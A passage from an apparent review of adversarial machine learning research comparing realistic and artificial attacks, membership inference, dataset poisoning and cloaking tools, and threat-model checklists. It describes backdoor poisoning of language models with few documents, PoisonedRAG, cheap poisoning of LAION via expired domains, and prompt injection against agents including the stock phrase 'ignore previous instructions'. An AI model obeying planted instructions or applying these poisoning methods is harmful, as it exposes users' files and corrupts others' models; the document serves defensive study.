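For text, the artificial attack changed characters, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy", and the realistic attack replaced words with synonyms. For botnets (networks of hijacked computers), the artificial attack was projected gradient descent, the standard many-step gradient attack, which altered traffic features freely. The realistic attack kept the features consistent, so that, for example, the number of bytes still equalled the number of connections times the bytes per connection. For Windows malware, the realistic attack edited the program files and ran them in an isolated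 environment to check that they still worked.

The table gives the percentage of realistic adversarial examples that each model classified correctly. The text results are for a second synonym attack that none of the models had trained on.

| Dataset | No hardening | Hardened on artificial examples | Hardened on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 12.2 | 19.6 | 27.5 |
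| Offensive tweets | 18.5 | 28.0 | 45.0 |
| News articles (AG News) | 32.4 | 39.9 | 45.7 |
| Neris botnet | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot botnet | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut botnet | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

Unrealistic examples worked as well as realistic ones against botnets, helped somewhat with text, and made almost no difference with malware. Using four times as many unrealistic examples did not improve the results for text or malware.

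For malware, Dyrmishi and colleagues also tried an attack that satisfied every numerical rule they could write down, including the one about imports. Hardening on its examples gave 75.8%, slightly worse than no hardening. A list of numbers can therefore satisfy all the known rules and still represent a real program poorly. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) proposes generating the training attacks directly on programs instead.

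To explain the differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues measured whether artificial and realistic attacks moved an input in the same direction, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The averages were about 0.9 for text and 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets, but 0.39 for malware. They also compared how far each attack moved a malicious program with the distance to the nearest program that the model correctly labelled harmless. The artificial attacks covered about 2% of that distance, while the realistic one went 42 times as far. In the botnet data, both attacks relied most on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443.

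This explanation is plausible, but three areas are too few to show which of these properties matters most. Each result also has a weakness. The "realistic" botnet attack changed numbers too. By design, those numbers always correspond to possible traffic, but the experiment did not send any traffic. The Rbot detector was poor to begin with, scoring 63.5 on a measure where guessing gives 50. In the text experiment, a spelling checker caught 87% of the character changes and 7% of the synonym changes, yet real spammers and phishers do misspell words. The malware result of 95.2% comes from testing a model on the same attack it had trained on.

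That last weakness matters because a defence can also fit one real attack too closely. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) studied detectors of malicious PDF files. Feature-space hardening protected detectors based on a file's content, but had limited effect on those based on its structure. So even within malicious PDF detection, the result can depend on which features the detector uses.

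Tong and colleagues then identified features that an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the malware, which they call conserved features. Removing a script's tag, for example, is a tiny numerical change but may stop the attack from running. Keeping these features fixed during feature-space hardening made the structural detectors robust as well. These models also resisted several other real attacks, whereas models hardened on one real attack were fragile against the others. Training against an artificial attacker that covers a wide range of possible changes can therefore work better than training against a single realistic one.

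### Network intrusion detection

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, combine an argument about access with an experiment on retraining. The argument rests on a review of attacks published since 2022 and a diagram of the steps an attacker would need. An outsider normally cannot edit the detector's features, and changes to packets may break the connection or the attack.

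They found three routes that might work: adding random bytes to packets, inferring the detector's behaviour from signs such as response times, and training a substitute model on similar traffic. But random changes can make traffic easier to detect, response times also vary for unrelated reasons, and the published attack that uses a substitute model assumes access to half of the target's training data.

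In their experiment, elShehaby and Matrawy gave the attacker full access to three models and let it edit the features directly, which they had argued was impractical. They retrained the models daily and attacked them with the first day's gradients. The table shows the percentage of malicious traffic each model detected under projected gradient descent.

| Model | Before the attack | Current gradients | Gradients one day old | Gradients two days old |
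|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected neural network | 100 | 50 | 90 | 86 |
| Convolutional neural network | 100 | 92 | 97 | 98 |
| Linear support vector machine | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The paper emphasises accuracy, which fell from 99.7% to 58.4% for the convolutional network and makes it look much weaker. Most of that drop came from false alarms. The researchers had also altered harmless traffic, which someone trying to evade detection would have no reason to do.

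These results show that gradients computed before retraining are much less useful to an attacker afterward, but the retrained models may not be more robust, since an attacker with fresh gradients might do as well as on the first day. The experiment also covered only three days of one dataset. elShehaby and Matrawy consider random changes the most practical attack, but they expect retraining to have little effect on them because they do not use gradients.

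In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026), the same two researchers asked whether a detector needs a dedicated defence. They tested about 2,200 configurations, with one to five hidden layers and 12 to 123 features. The best was a network with one hidden layer, about 30 features and ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. Under the largest changes they tested, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against this network and more than 50% of the time against deeper ReLU networks with adversarial training.

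The deeper networks also used all the features, so the comparison changed several things at once and doesn't show whether adversarial training would have improved the small network too. More seriously, the researchers say ReLU helps because its zero outputs block the gradient. Athalye and colleagues exposed this same fault in image defences in 2018, so the network may be less robust than it appears. The researchers tested only white-box gradient attacks on features and left realistic changes to future work, so they haven't shown that their defence is practical.

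### Traffic signs and whole cars

Driving studies have tested attacks rather than hardening, but they show which errors a defence would have to prevent. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed stop signs with adversarial patterns and filmed them from 45 down to 4 metres. They measured how often each detector missed the sign at each distance, then put these rates into a driving simulator in which the car also had software to track objects, plan its path and control its brakes.

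On average, the five combinations of attack and detector hid the sign between 5% and 71% of the time, but none made the car run a stop sign at 25 to 35 miles per hour. The attacks worked best at long range, but the car recognised the sign before it had to brake. At 30 miles per hour the braking distance was about 15 metres, and one detector recognised the altered sign in 90% of frames at 15 to 20 metres.

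Wang and colleagues then designed attacks for the distances that matter, between the point where the sign first becomes visible to the car and the point where the car can no longer stop. They also corrected the mix of sign sizes used to prepare the pattern, since earlier attacks had treated all sizes as equally common. A sign's size in the picture, $s$, is inversely proportional to its distance, so a camera moving at constant speed records sizes with a frequency proportional to $1/s^2$. The new attacks raised the rate of violations by about 70 percentage points on average, although one that succeeded in every run at 35 miles per hour succeeded in only 10% of runs at 25.

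The earlier attacks were sometimes harmful too. When the simulated car braked gently, and so had to start slowing further from the sign, one of them caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracking setting and 50% with another. An earlier attack that used a patterned T-shirt to hide a pedestrian caused collisions in 47% of runs on average. A high detector error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether an attack is dangerous, because the outcome depends on when the errors occur and what the rest of the car does.

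Tests on real cars gave similarly uneven results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which appeared at a security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested three published attacks on four recent car models. They prepared each attack on two substitute models and tried to hide stop signs or speed-limit signs, depending on which the car could recognise.

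Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested the attacks on other laboratory models. Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign recognition. One came from the attack with the lowest reported laboratory rate, 18.9%. The attack with the highest, 89.8%, failed on every car, so the laboratory rates did not predict which attack would work best.

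Wang and colleagues found a possible partial explanation in the cars' memory. Three of the four cars could detect a sign for one second, lose it from view for a minute and still keep it in memory until they had driven past. An attacker hiding a sign from such a car must succeed at every moment when the car might recognise it. If the chance of success at each of $n$ independent moments is $p$, the overall chance is $p^n$. An attacker who wants the car to detect a false sign needs only one success, so the overall chance is $1-(1-p)^n$. With ten moments, hiding a sign 90% of the time succeeds overall only 35% of the time, while making a false sign appear 10% of the time succeeds 65% of the time. The memory therefore makes signs harder to hide but false signs easier to introduce, though the researchers did not test false signs on the cars.

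But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car that did not remember signs resisted every attack, and the car that failed did remember them. The test conditions may also have made the cars look safer than they are. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 miles per hour, which gives a car about 22 seconds to recognise a sign over 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 miles per hour.

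### When an artificial attacker is a fair substitute

Tong and colleagues offer a practical test in which a defender hardens one copy of a model on the artificial attack and another on a real attack, then compares how well they withstand the real one. The test should also include attacks that neither copy trained on, because a model can fit one real attack too closely. A small trial may be enough, since adding more artificial examples did not help in the malware experiment.

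Protection against an artificial attacker is most likely to help against real ones if they can change the same features, in the same directions and by similar amounts. It is likely to fail if real changes are larger than those used in training, as Google found when it hardened Gmail's file scanner against changes of a few bytes. It can also fail if other parts of the product, such as a car's memory, determine whether an error has consequences.

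None of these experiments involved language-model agents, but the same distinction applies to them. A language model converts words into numbers, and an artificial attack could change those numbers in ways that no text would. Another could repeat a stock phrase, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. The four constraints take a different form for a real attacker. The attacker can edit a web page or an email but not the user's request. The text has to survive filters and changes of format, and it should not make a user who reads it suspicious. The agent also has to carry out the harmful action, not just repeat a phrase.

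These studies leave open a comparison that would need three copies of one agent: one without hardening, one hardened on artificial instructions, and one hardened on planted instructions that had already made a working agent do something harmful. People who had not seen the training attacks would then try to hijack all three. Researchers would count the harmful actions each copy completed, such as sending private files to a stranger, and the ordinary tasks it failed or refused. If both hardened copies resisted equally well, developers could keep training on artificial instructions, which is cheaper. If only the copy hardened on working attacks improved, a good score against artificial instructions would be weak evidence that an agent can safely be given access to someone's email.

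## How overstated and understated results mislead deployment decisions

A company deciding whether to give an agent access to someone's email needs to know how likely an attack is, how much damage it could do and how well the available defences work. Research can overstate or understate any of these, and each error leads to a different deployment mistake.

| Error | Example | What someone might wrongly do |
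|---|---|---|
| Attack overstated | A forecast about AI attacks; weak membership inference | Spend the security budget on a rare threat, or trust a false match |
| Attack understated | The belief that poisoning needs a large share of the data | Train on public data without checking it |
| Defence overstated | Tools that "cloak" photographs from face recognition | Post pictures they would otherwise have kept private |
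| Defence understated | Ordinary training methods that reduce privacy leaks | Use no protection because none is perfect |

### A forecast with a missing word

In October 2019, the technology advisory firm Gartner (2019) named AI security one of its top ten trends for 2020. Gartner's *Top 10 Strategic Technology Trends for 2020* (2020) added a prediction that through 2022, 30% of "all AI cyberattacks" would use poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples. It gave no data or method for the figure and did not define an AI cyberattack. The same page describes scammers using machine learning to imitate a relative's writing style, so the term may include attacks that use AI against people.

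Other writers left out the word "AI". Hiter (2021), in *What Is Adversarial Machine Learning?*, an article for technology executives, reported the forecast as 30% of all cyberattacks. Apruzzese and colleagues made the same mistake in the paper that argued real attackers don't compute gradients. If, hypothetically, 1,000 of a million cyberattacks involved AI, Gartner's version would predict 300 attacks on AI systems and the shortened version 300,000.

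Nobody can check Gartner's version without a definition and a count of AI cyberattacks. The shortened version, which implied that attacks on machine learning made up nearly a third of all cybercrime, was almost certainly wrong. In January 2023, just after the forecast period, Microsoft's *Six Security Considerations for Machine Learning Solutions* (2023) described these attacks as "not common today". Although this was a judgement rather than a measurement, Microsoft's staff would hardly have made it if the shortened version had been true.

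The forecast still served as an argument for spending. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) quoted it accurately and counted it among the "compelling reasons to secure ML systems". Apruzzese and colleagues cited their version as one of the warnings practitioners had ignored. Anyone who believed that version would think a security team busy with stolen passwords and unpatched software was neglecting almost a third of its job. A manager could have moved staff from these common problems to attacks the company had never seen.

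### How to score a membership test

Membership inference can do harm. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a particular disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns the diagnosis. But many papers made these attacks seem more useful than they were, because researchers tested them on equal numbers of members and non-members and reported how often the attacks were right.

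Members, the people whose data was used to train the model, are usually a small minority of those an attacker might ask about. We can compare two tests on a hypothetical population of 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom are members.

| | Broad test | Cautious test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of members it flags | 60% | 10% |
| Share of non-members it flags | 40% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy on an equal mix | 60% | 55% |
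| Members flagged | 600 | 100 |
| Non-members flagged | 39,600 | 99 |
| Flags that are correct | 1.5% | 50% |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule. If $\pi$ is the share of members in the population, $T$ the share of members the test flags and $F$ the share of non-members it flags, the share of correct flags is

$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}.$$

The broad test has higher accuracy, but the people it flags are barely more likely to be members than people picked at random, of whom 1% would be. An insurer that acted on its flags would be wrong about more than 98 of every 100 people flagged. The cautious test misses most members, but half of the people it flags were in the data.

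In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) recommended measuring how many members (records in the training data) an attack finds at a very low false-alarm rate, such as 0.1%. They re-examined a simple attack that classes a record as a member if the model's loss on it is low. On CIFAR-10 pictures, the attack was about 60% accurate, but it found no members at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which the attack ranked as most likely to be members, 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest loss, none were. The attack was good at identifying pictures that had not been in the training data, but revealing this seldom harms anyone.

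It failed because some pictures are easy. A model may have a low loss on a clear photograph of a horse whether or not it trained on that photograph. Carlini and colleagues corrected for this in their own attack, LiRA, short for Likelihood Ratio Attack. The attacker trains many models like the target, 256 in most of the experiments, half of them with the record and half without. The attacker notes how confident each one is about the record and fits one bell curve to each half. If $s$ is the target model's confidence, suitably rescaled, the attacker calculates

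$$\Lambda = \frac{p(s \mid \text{record in the training data})}{p(s \mid \text{record not in the training data})}$$

and flags the record if $\Lambda$ is large enough. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more classes.

Accuracy can understate a serious attack as well as overstate a weak one. An attack that identified one person in a thousand with certainty and guessed about everyone else would look worthless at 50.05% accuracy, but it would still expose every person it identified. Carlini and colleagues warned that methods that had seemed private under older attacks might not be.

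LiRA's results may be too favourable to the attacker. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, point out that earlier tests often used models that were much more confident about their training data than about new data. Developers normally try to prevent this because it tends to make a model perform worse. Researchers had also set the threshold for $\Lambda$ using the target's training records, although an attacker who already had those records would not need the attack.

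Jebreel and colleagues trained less overconfident models and required the attacker to set the threshold using the attacker's own models. When 1% of the candidate records were members of the training set, an average of 67% of the records LiRA flagged on CIFAR-10 were members. This figure varied widely between target models, and an attacker could not tell whether it was high or low for a given target. The set of flagged records also changed considerably when the researchers repeated the training. They do not conclude that the risk is gone, because an attacker can use even an unreliable flag to decide whom to investigate further.

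### Membership tests on language models

With language models, the test data is a problem as well as the scoring. Researchers often lack a fair set of non-members, and newer documents differ from the training data in ways that an attack can exploit. In *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tested six datasets from the literature with a classifier that used only the words in each text and not the language model. It found strong differences between members and non-members in all six. A high attack score on such a dataset may therefore not measure what the model remembers at all.

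When researchers remove these differences, most attacks do little better than guessing. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) offers two explanations. A model that sees each document once among a vast number may retain little trace of it. Members and non-members also share so many phrases that the boundary between them is unclear. A stronger attack might overcome the first problem but not the second, which requires a better definition of membership.

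Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether earlier attacks had been too weak. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters to run LiRA properly. They measured the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, which is 50% for guessing. Under typical training conditions, this chance never reached 70%, and it was 55% for the largest model. Training a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the figure from 62% to 74%.

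An author who suspects that a company trained a model on their novel might turn to a membership inference test. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that such a test cannot settle the question. Estimating the test's false positive rate would require a sample of comparable novels that could have been in the training data but were not, and nobody can properly collect that sample after the model has been trained. An author who relied on a published accuracy figure could therefore bring a case on very weak evidence.

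A company could wrongly treat a failed membership inference attack as proof that its model protects privacy. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how well membership inference worked on a text and how easily they could extract that text from the model. A model might therefore pass a membership test and still reproduce someone's address. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) calls for a shared benchmark with several measures, because accuracy alone may reflect quirks of the dataset or the model's design.

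### Poisoning and the share of the data

Poisoning attacks can seem harmless to someone who trains on billions of web pages if the attacker needs to control 10% of the training data, as in many of the papers described earlier. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) rates poisoning an average company's model as "unrealistic" if the attacker has limited knowledge and "impractical" if the attacker knows everything, partly because an attacker who has to modify a lot of data could put the effort to better use elsewhere.

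In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could cheaply tamper with a very large dataset. LAION-400M is a list of links to about 400 million captioned pictures, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Some of the links lead to expired domains. An attacker can buy one and put a different picture at the old address, so that developers download something the dataset's creators never saw. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, this method could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 pictures, for about 60 dollars.

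A backdoor may need far less poisoned data than that. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used were about 0.00016% of their largest model's training data. Collecting ten times as much data does not make the attacker's job ten times harder, and may make it easier by including more sites where the attacker can post. The attacker may need even less if a product looks up documents when it answers a question. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an attack on such systems, PoisonedRAG, that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents for each question.

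These results don't show that criminals can easily poison a commercial language model. Souly and colleagues' main backdoor produced gibberish, which is simple to teach. A backdoor that inserts subtle flaws into computer code might need many more examples. Their largest model was also much smaller than leading commercial models, and companies train their models further before release, which may weaken a backdoor. The attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters and later get the trigger into the model's input. The 60-dollar figure is the price of placing pictures in a dataset, not of making a model misbehave.

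Still, developers who dismissed poisoning because of the 10% assumption could have skipped easy precautions. The creators of a dataset can publish a digital fingerprint of each picture, so that developers can tell if the picture at an address has changed. Raff and colleagues recommend something similar, a cryptographic signature on each record and its label. But a signature only reveals later changes, so it does not help if the attacker's document was already on the web when the developer collected it, as in the threat that Souly and colleagues studied.

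Samuel Bowman's 2022 paper *The Dangers of Underclaiming* described a related habit among natural language processing researchers, who tried to resist hype but kept citing old failures as if they applied to current systems. One of his examples was a 2017 experiment in which adding a distracting sentence to a passage made reading-comprehension programs give wrong answers. Newer models did much better on the same test, but papers continued to cite it as evidence of what such programs could not do. Bowman thought this damaged researchers' credibility and left people less prepared for more capable systems.

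He was writing about what models can do, but estimates of what attackers can do go out of date in the same way. "Attackers need 10% of the data" was an assumption in particular experiments, and it became misleading when readers treated it as a lasting limit.

### Photographs that were meant to resist recognition

Overstated defences can harm people who have no security team to advise them. Fawkes and LowKey are tools for people who don't want face-recognition companies to identify them. Before posting a photograph, the user runs it through the tool, which makes small changes that people hardly notice. If a company trains a model on the altered photographs, the model should learn the wrong features and fail to recognise the person in an unaltered one. People downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times.

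Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both tools in 2022, in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, and found that a company could defeat them in two ways. It could use a copy of the tool to alter some of its own pictures, then train a model to recognise faces despite the changes. Or it could wait for newer face-recognition models, which coped with pictures altered to fool older ones.

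The second way is especially troubling because the user cannot respond to it. The company can keep a posted photograph for years and try every new model on it, and an improved version of Fawkes does not protect photographs the company already has. This differs from the common description in security research, in which attackers and defenders take turns.

Artists have a similar problem with image generators that imitate their style. Tools such as Glaze and Mist alter a painting slightly so that a model trained on it learns the style badly. In 2024, Robert Hönig and colleagues showed that imitators could get around the most popular of these tools with simple methods, such as enlarging the picture with standard software before training. The researchers asked people to compare the imitations and concluded that every tool they tested left artists vulnerable.

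Cloaking may still stop a careless imitator or a company with an old model. Whether that is enough depends on how long the user needs protection. An artist who wants to discourage casual copying for a few months might benefit, but a person hiding from a violent former partner needs the cloak to work against every future model. If that person believes the tool works, they may post pictures they would otherwise have kept offline.

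The failure of Fawkes, a privacy tool, in the face-recognition study is weak evidence that companies are safe from poisoning, though Raff and colleagues cite the study as evidence that poisoning attacks are often ineffective. Fawkes users have to fool whatever model a company builds, whenever it builds it, while someone planting a backdoor needs to succeed against only one training run.

### What partial protection is worth

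So many defences have been broken that developers may dismiss any that lacks a mathematical guarantee, and those who do may end up using no defence at all. For membership inference, the guarantee comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the model and adds random noise during training. A strong guarantee takes considerable extra computation and makes the model less accurate, so many developers don't use it.

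Jebreel and colleagues measured how far ordinary training methods reduced LiRA's success on CIFAR-10. They tested methods against overfitting, such as training on randomly rotated or recoloured copies of each picture, which stop a model from relying too heavily on individual examples. They also tried starting from a model already trained on a different collection of pictures.

| Training method | Accuracy on new pictures (%) | Members LiRA found, at 0.1% false alarms (%) |
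|---|---|---|
| As in earlier tests of LiRA | 93.6 | 10.3 |
| Stronger methods against overfitting | 94.1 | 2.7 |
| The same, starting from a pretrained model | 97.0 | 0.5 |

Out of every 10,000 members, LiRA would find about 1,030 with the original training and about 50 with the pretrained model. Accuracy also improved, so a developer would have reason to use these methods even if privacy were not a concern. The pretrained model had a different design, which may explain some of the improvement.

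These figures are averages, and the remaining 50 people may be those with the most unusual records. The test does not cover anyone whose pictures were in the pretraining data. A protection can also look better than it is if a developer tests it only with a weak attack, such as an early one. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) explains that early attacks used one threshold for all records, and that adjusting the threshold to each record greatly improves them.

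The value of partial protection depends largely on whether the attacker can keep trying. Suppose a defence halves the number of phishing pages that get past a detector. A researcher could fairly report that half of the attacks still succeed, but the phisher would collect about half as many passwords, which is a substantial benefit. If a defence instead stops half of the attempts to extract a secret key from a chatbot, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 99.9% chance of getting the key, and they need it only once. That defence is almost worthless unless the company notices the failed attempts and blocks the attacker.

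A paper that reports only that an attack "broke" a defence omits three facts a company needs for this calculation. The company must know how often the attack fails, whether repeated attempts are independent and what each attempt costs.

### What practitioners believe

Surveys consistently find that people who build AI products know or care little about these attacks. In 2020, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere surveyed 28 organisations. Microsoft reports that 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, and that security analysts generally considered the risk futuristic. According to Raff and colleagues, only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. Most participants did not know how to respond to such attacks, and poisoning attacks worried them most.

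Apruzzese and colleagues summarise the studies that followed. In 2021, many developers told Franziska Boenisch and colleagues that they had never thought about securing their models. In 2022, Lukas Bieringer and colleagues found that most developers did not understand the subject well enough to secure a working product, though a third felt insecure about it. The same year, practitioners generally replied "Why do so?" when Kathrin Grosse and colleagues asked them about countermeasures.

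*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* adds less new evidence than its February 2026 publication date suggests. The researchers surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity, and 15 students who tried two training exercises. Five of the professionals had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. Of the eight who had worked with neural networks, five chose poisoning as the best description of an attack on such networks.

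The study reports that professionals with a background in security were more concerned about these attacks, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. But with 12 people, the evidence for that contrast is thin. The probability of seeing such a strong association by chance was 3.5% for work experience in security and 5.6% for work experience in machine learning. These probabilities are nearly the same, although they fall on either side of the customary 5% limit.

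Surveys of attitudes cannot show whether practitioners are wrong. Someone who has never thought about an attack may give the same answer as someone who has studied it and decided to deal with other threats first. Konstantin Berlin of Sophos clearly belonged to the second group. He noted that detectors already missed many attacks that were more common and asked, "why prioritize this one?" A better survey would ask people which attacks they had considered, what evidence they had used and what they had chosen to work on instead. The fear of poisoning needs the same scrutiny, since the attack may be famous because of Microsoft's chatbot Tay rather than because it is likely.

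### Whether ordinary security should come first

Raff and colleagues think most companies are right not to build robust models yet. They compare the cost of errors with and without hardening. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy that hardening sacrifices. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and their equation lets the hardened model handle attacks as well as it handles other inputs. If all errors cost the same, hardening pays only when

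$$pA > z.$$

If a model is 95% accurate on ordinary inputs, attacks make up 1% of inputs, and every attack fools it, its overall accuracy is 94.05%. A company should accept a hardened model only if that model's overall accuracy is higher. The photo classifiers that Kang and colleagues hardened against changes of 8 levels lost much more accuracy, falling from 86.7% to 79.8%. About 8% of all inputs would have to be attacks to justify that loss.

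An error that an attacker causes may cost far more than an ordinary one. If $c_a$ is the cost of a successful attack and $c_n$ the cost of an ordinary error, the two models break even when

$$\frac{c_a}{c_n} = \frac{(1-p)\,z}{p\,(A-z)}.$$

For the photo classifiers, with 1% of inputs being attacks, the ratio is about 8.6. A bank might well lose more than nine times as much to a fraudster as to an honest customer whose loan it misjudged, because the fraudster disappears with the money. So there can be a case for hardening even when attacks are rare. But real hardened models still fail on many attacks, and Raff and colleagues estimate that training one can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

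They recommend trying cheaper measures first. A company can require a credit card before anyone queries a model, retrain regularly so that prepared attacks stop working, and have people check a random sample of the model's decisions. These checks would also help to estimate $p$. If reviewers find no attacks among 3,000 random inputs, attacks probably make up less than 0.1% of all inputs, provided that the reviewers can recognise them.

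Raff and colleagues apply this advice to eight cases, including a fraud that cost a Chinese tax authority 77 million dollars. The criminals had used other people's photographs and deepfakes to pass face recognition. Raff and colleagues suggest that the authority could have registered people in person and given each a cryptographic key, which would have been more reliable than improving the face-recognition model. For the Cylance bypass, by contrast, they regard robust machine learning as one of the few workable options, because anyone could buy the product and take it apart.

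They make part of the counter-argument themselves. As a company improves its ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in, so they want robustness in every company's long-term plans. They advise governments, banks and companies that supply models to others to address robustness now, because these organizations have richer or more determined enemies. They also defend research on attacks that nobody has used, because it helps explain what models learn.

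The calculation treats $p$ as fixed, but attackers choose their targets. If word spreads that a bank's fraud detector is easy to fool, adversarial inputs can rise from 1% to 5% of the total within weeks, while hardening a model may take months. A company that waits for attacks to become common may therefore act too late. The researchers also relied on their own judgement to rate how likely each attack is, and the results on poisoning show how quickly such a judgement can become doubtful.

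The advice to restrict access is harder to follow with agents, because an assistant that reads incoming email has to accept text from strangers, and people already plant instructions on public web pages. Ordinary security can still limit the damage. For example, a company can require the user's approval before the assistant sends files to a new address, which works even when an attack on the model succeeds.

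## Checklists and reviewing rules for realistic threat models

A company can compare a published attack with its other risks only if the paper makes clear what the attacker knew, could do and had to spend. Many papers leave this unclear, so researchers have proposed standards, and some conferences have turned similar ideas into rules.

### Conflicting labels

Apruzzese and colleagues found that papers at leading security conferences define "white-box" and "black-box" in incompatible ways. For Co and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, parameters and training data. Shan and colleagues use the same label for an attacker who does not have the training data. Hui and colleagues call an attacker with almost exactly this knowledge "gray-box".

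Papers also use "black-box" to mean different things. Co and colleagues' black-box attacker knows nothing about the target and has no similar data for training a substitute model. Suya and colleagues use the term for an attacker who already has trained models for the same task and can query the target. If the second attack succeeds more often, a reader may credit its method for a difference that came from the attacker's greater starting resources.

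Researchers also disagree about how much a white-box attacker knows. Real attackers face a whole product, so a white-box attacker should know all of it, but in most papers the term covers only knowledge of the model.

Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to drop labels such as "white-box" and state whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component. In the attack on Gmail's malware scanning, for example, an outsider could have had perfect knowledge of the published model, Magika, but only limited knowledge of the rules that send files to different scanners. Calling the attack "white-box" would hide this difference, which matters because one of those rules would have stopped the attack if the researchers had not removed ".pdf" from the file's name.

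They similarly ask authors who use the term "access" to specify whether the attacker can read a component, change it or only send it queries, and whether the answers contain a label, a score or several scores.

The new vocabulary leaves some vagueness. An attacker who has half the training data and one who has read a press release both have "limited" knowledge, so authors still need to list what the attacker knows.

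### Four recommendations

The vocabulary is part of a broader recommendation that threat models cover whole ML systems. Researchers should describe what the attacker knows about steps such as preprocessing, and should let the attacker feed arbitrary inputs to the model only if a real attacker could. They should also consider attackers who ignore the model and target the hardware or source code around it.

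Apruzzese and colleagues also want every threat model to include costs. A defender would first estimate how probable an attack is by comparing the attacker's likely gain with the attacker's cost. Combining that probability with the possible damage gives the risk, which the defender can weigh against the price of a countermeasure. Papers need separate figures for the attacker and the defender because the attacker's gain may be much smaller or larger than the victim's loss.

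Of the resources an attack requires, human effort is the hardest to measure. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating how long researchers took to write the attack's code, for example from its repository's change history. They call this method imperfect, and it would miss days spent reading or pursuing ideas that never became code.

Their recommendation on industry is directed more at companies than at authors. When researchers found that certain character changes made Google Translate produce wrong translations, outsiders could not tell whether the fault was in the model or in the preprocessing. Companies could help by publishing outlines of their systems, assigning staff to answer researchers' questions, or offering bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) with clear rules about what researchers may test.

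Finally, Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to release code under a "just culture", which treats mistakes as lessons and looks for their causes in how people organise the work. A blame culture gives researchers a reason to hide code that might contain errors. The group was glad that the DeepSec paper stayed in its conference's proceedings despite its flaws.

They write that researchers "must" follow all four recommendations, but add that a paper can ignore them and still be valid. They do not intend the recommendations as grounds for rejection.

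### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues had published a checklist for testing defences almost four years earlier. Of its 25 main items, nine cover severe flaws, nine cover common pitfalls and seven cover special cases. The first item is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. The table sorts the other eight items about severe flaws by whether they mainly concern realism or rigour.

| Item | Mainly concerns |
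|---|---|
| State a precise threat model | Realism |
| Test the complete defence with adaptive attacks | Rigour |
| Release the code and the trained model | Rigour |
| Report accuracy when nobody is attacking | Realism |
| Check that stronger attacks succeed more often | Rigour |
| Show how success grows with the size of the permitted change | Rigour |
| Check that adaptive attacks beat all others | Rigour |
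| Describe every attack and its settings | Rigour |

The most direct demand for realism is in the item on threat models, which says that if authors justify a defence on security grounds, their threat model must realistically describe some adversary. They must also justify any limit on the size of the attacker's changes. A model's accuracy when it is not under attack also matters for realism, because a company that uses a defence has to accept any accuracy lost as a result.

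Most items in the other two groups concern rigour. Evaluators should try several kinds of attack, including some that do not use gradients, and check that doubling the number of steps does not help the attacker. They should test a new attack on defences that others have already broken, to confirm that the attack works. For realism, the checklist recommends that researchers who propose a general defence for images also test it on rotated, shifted and noisy pictures.

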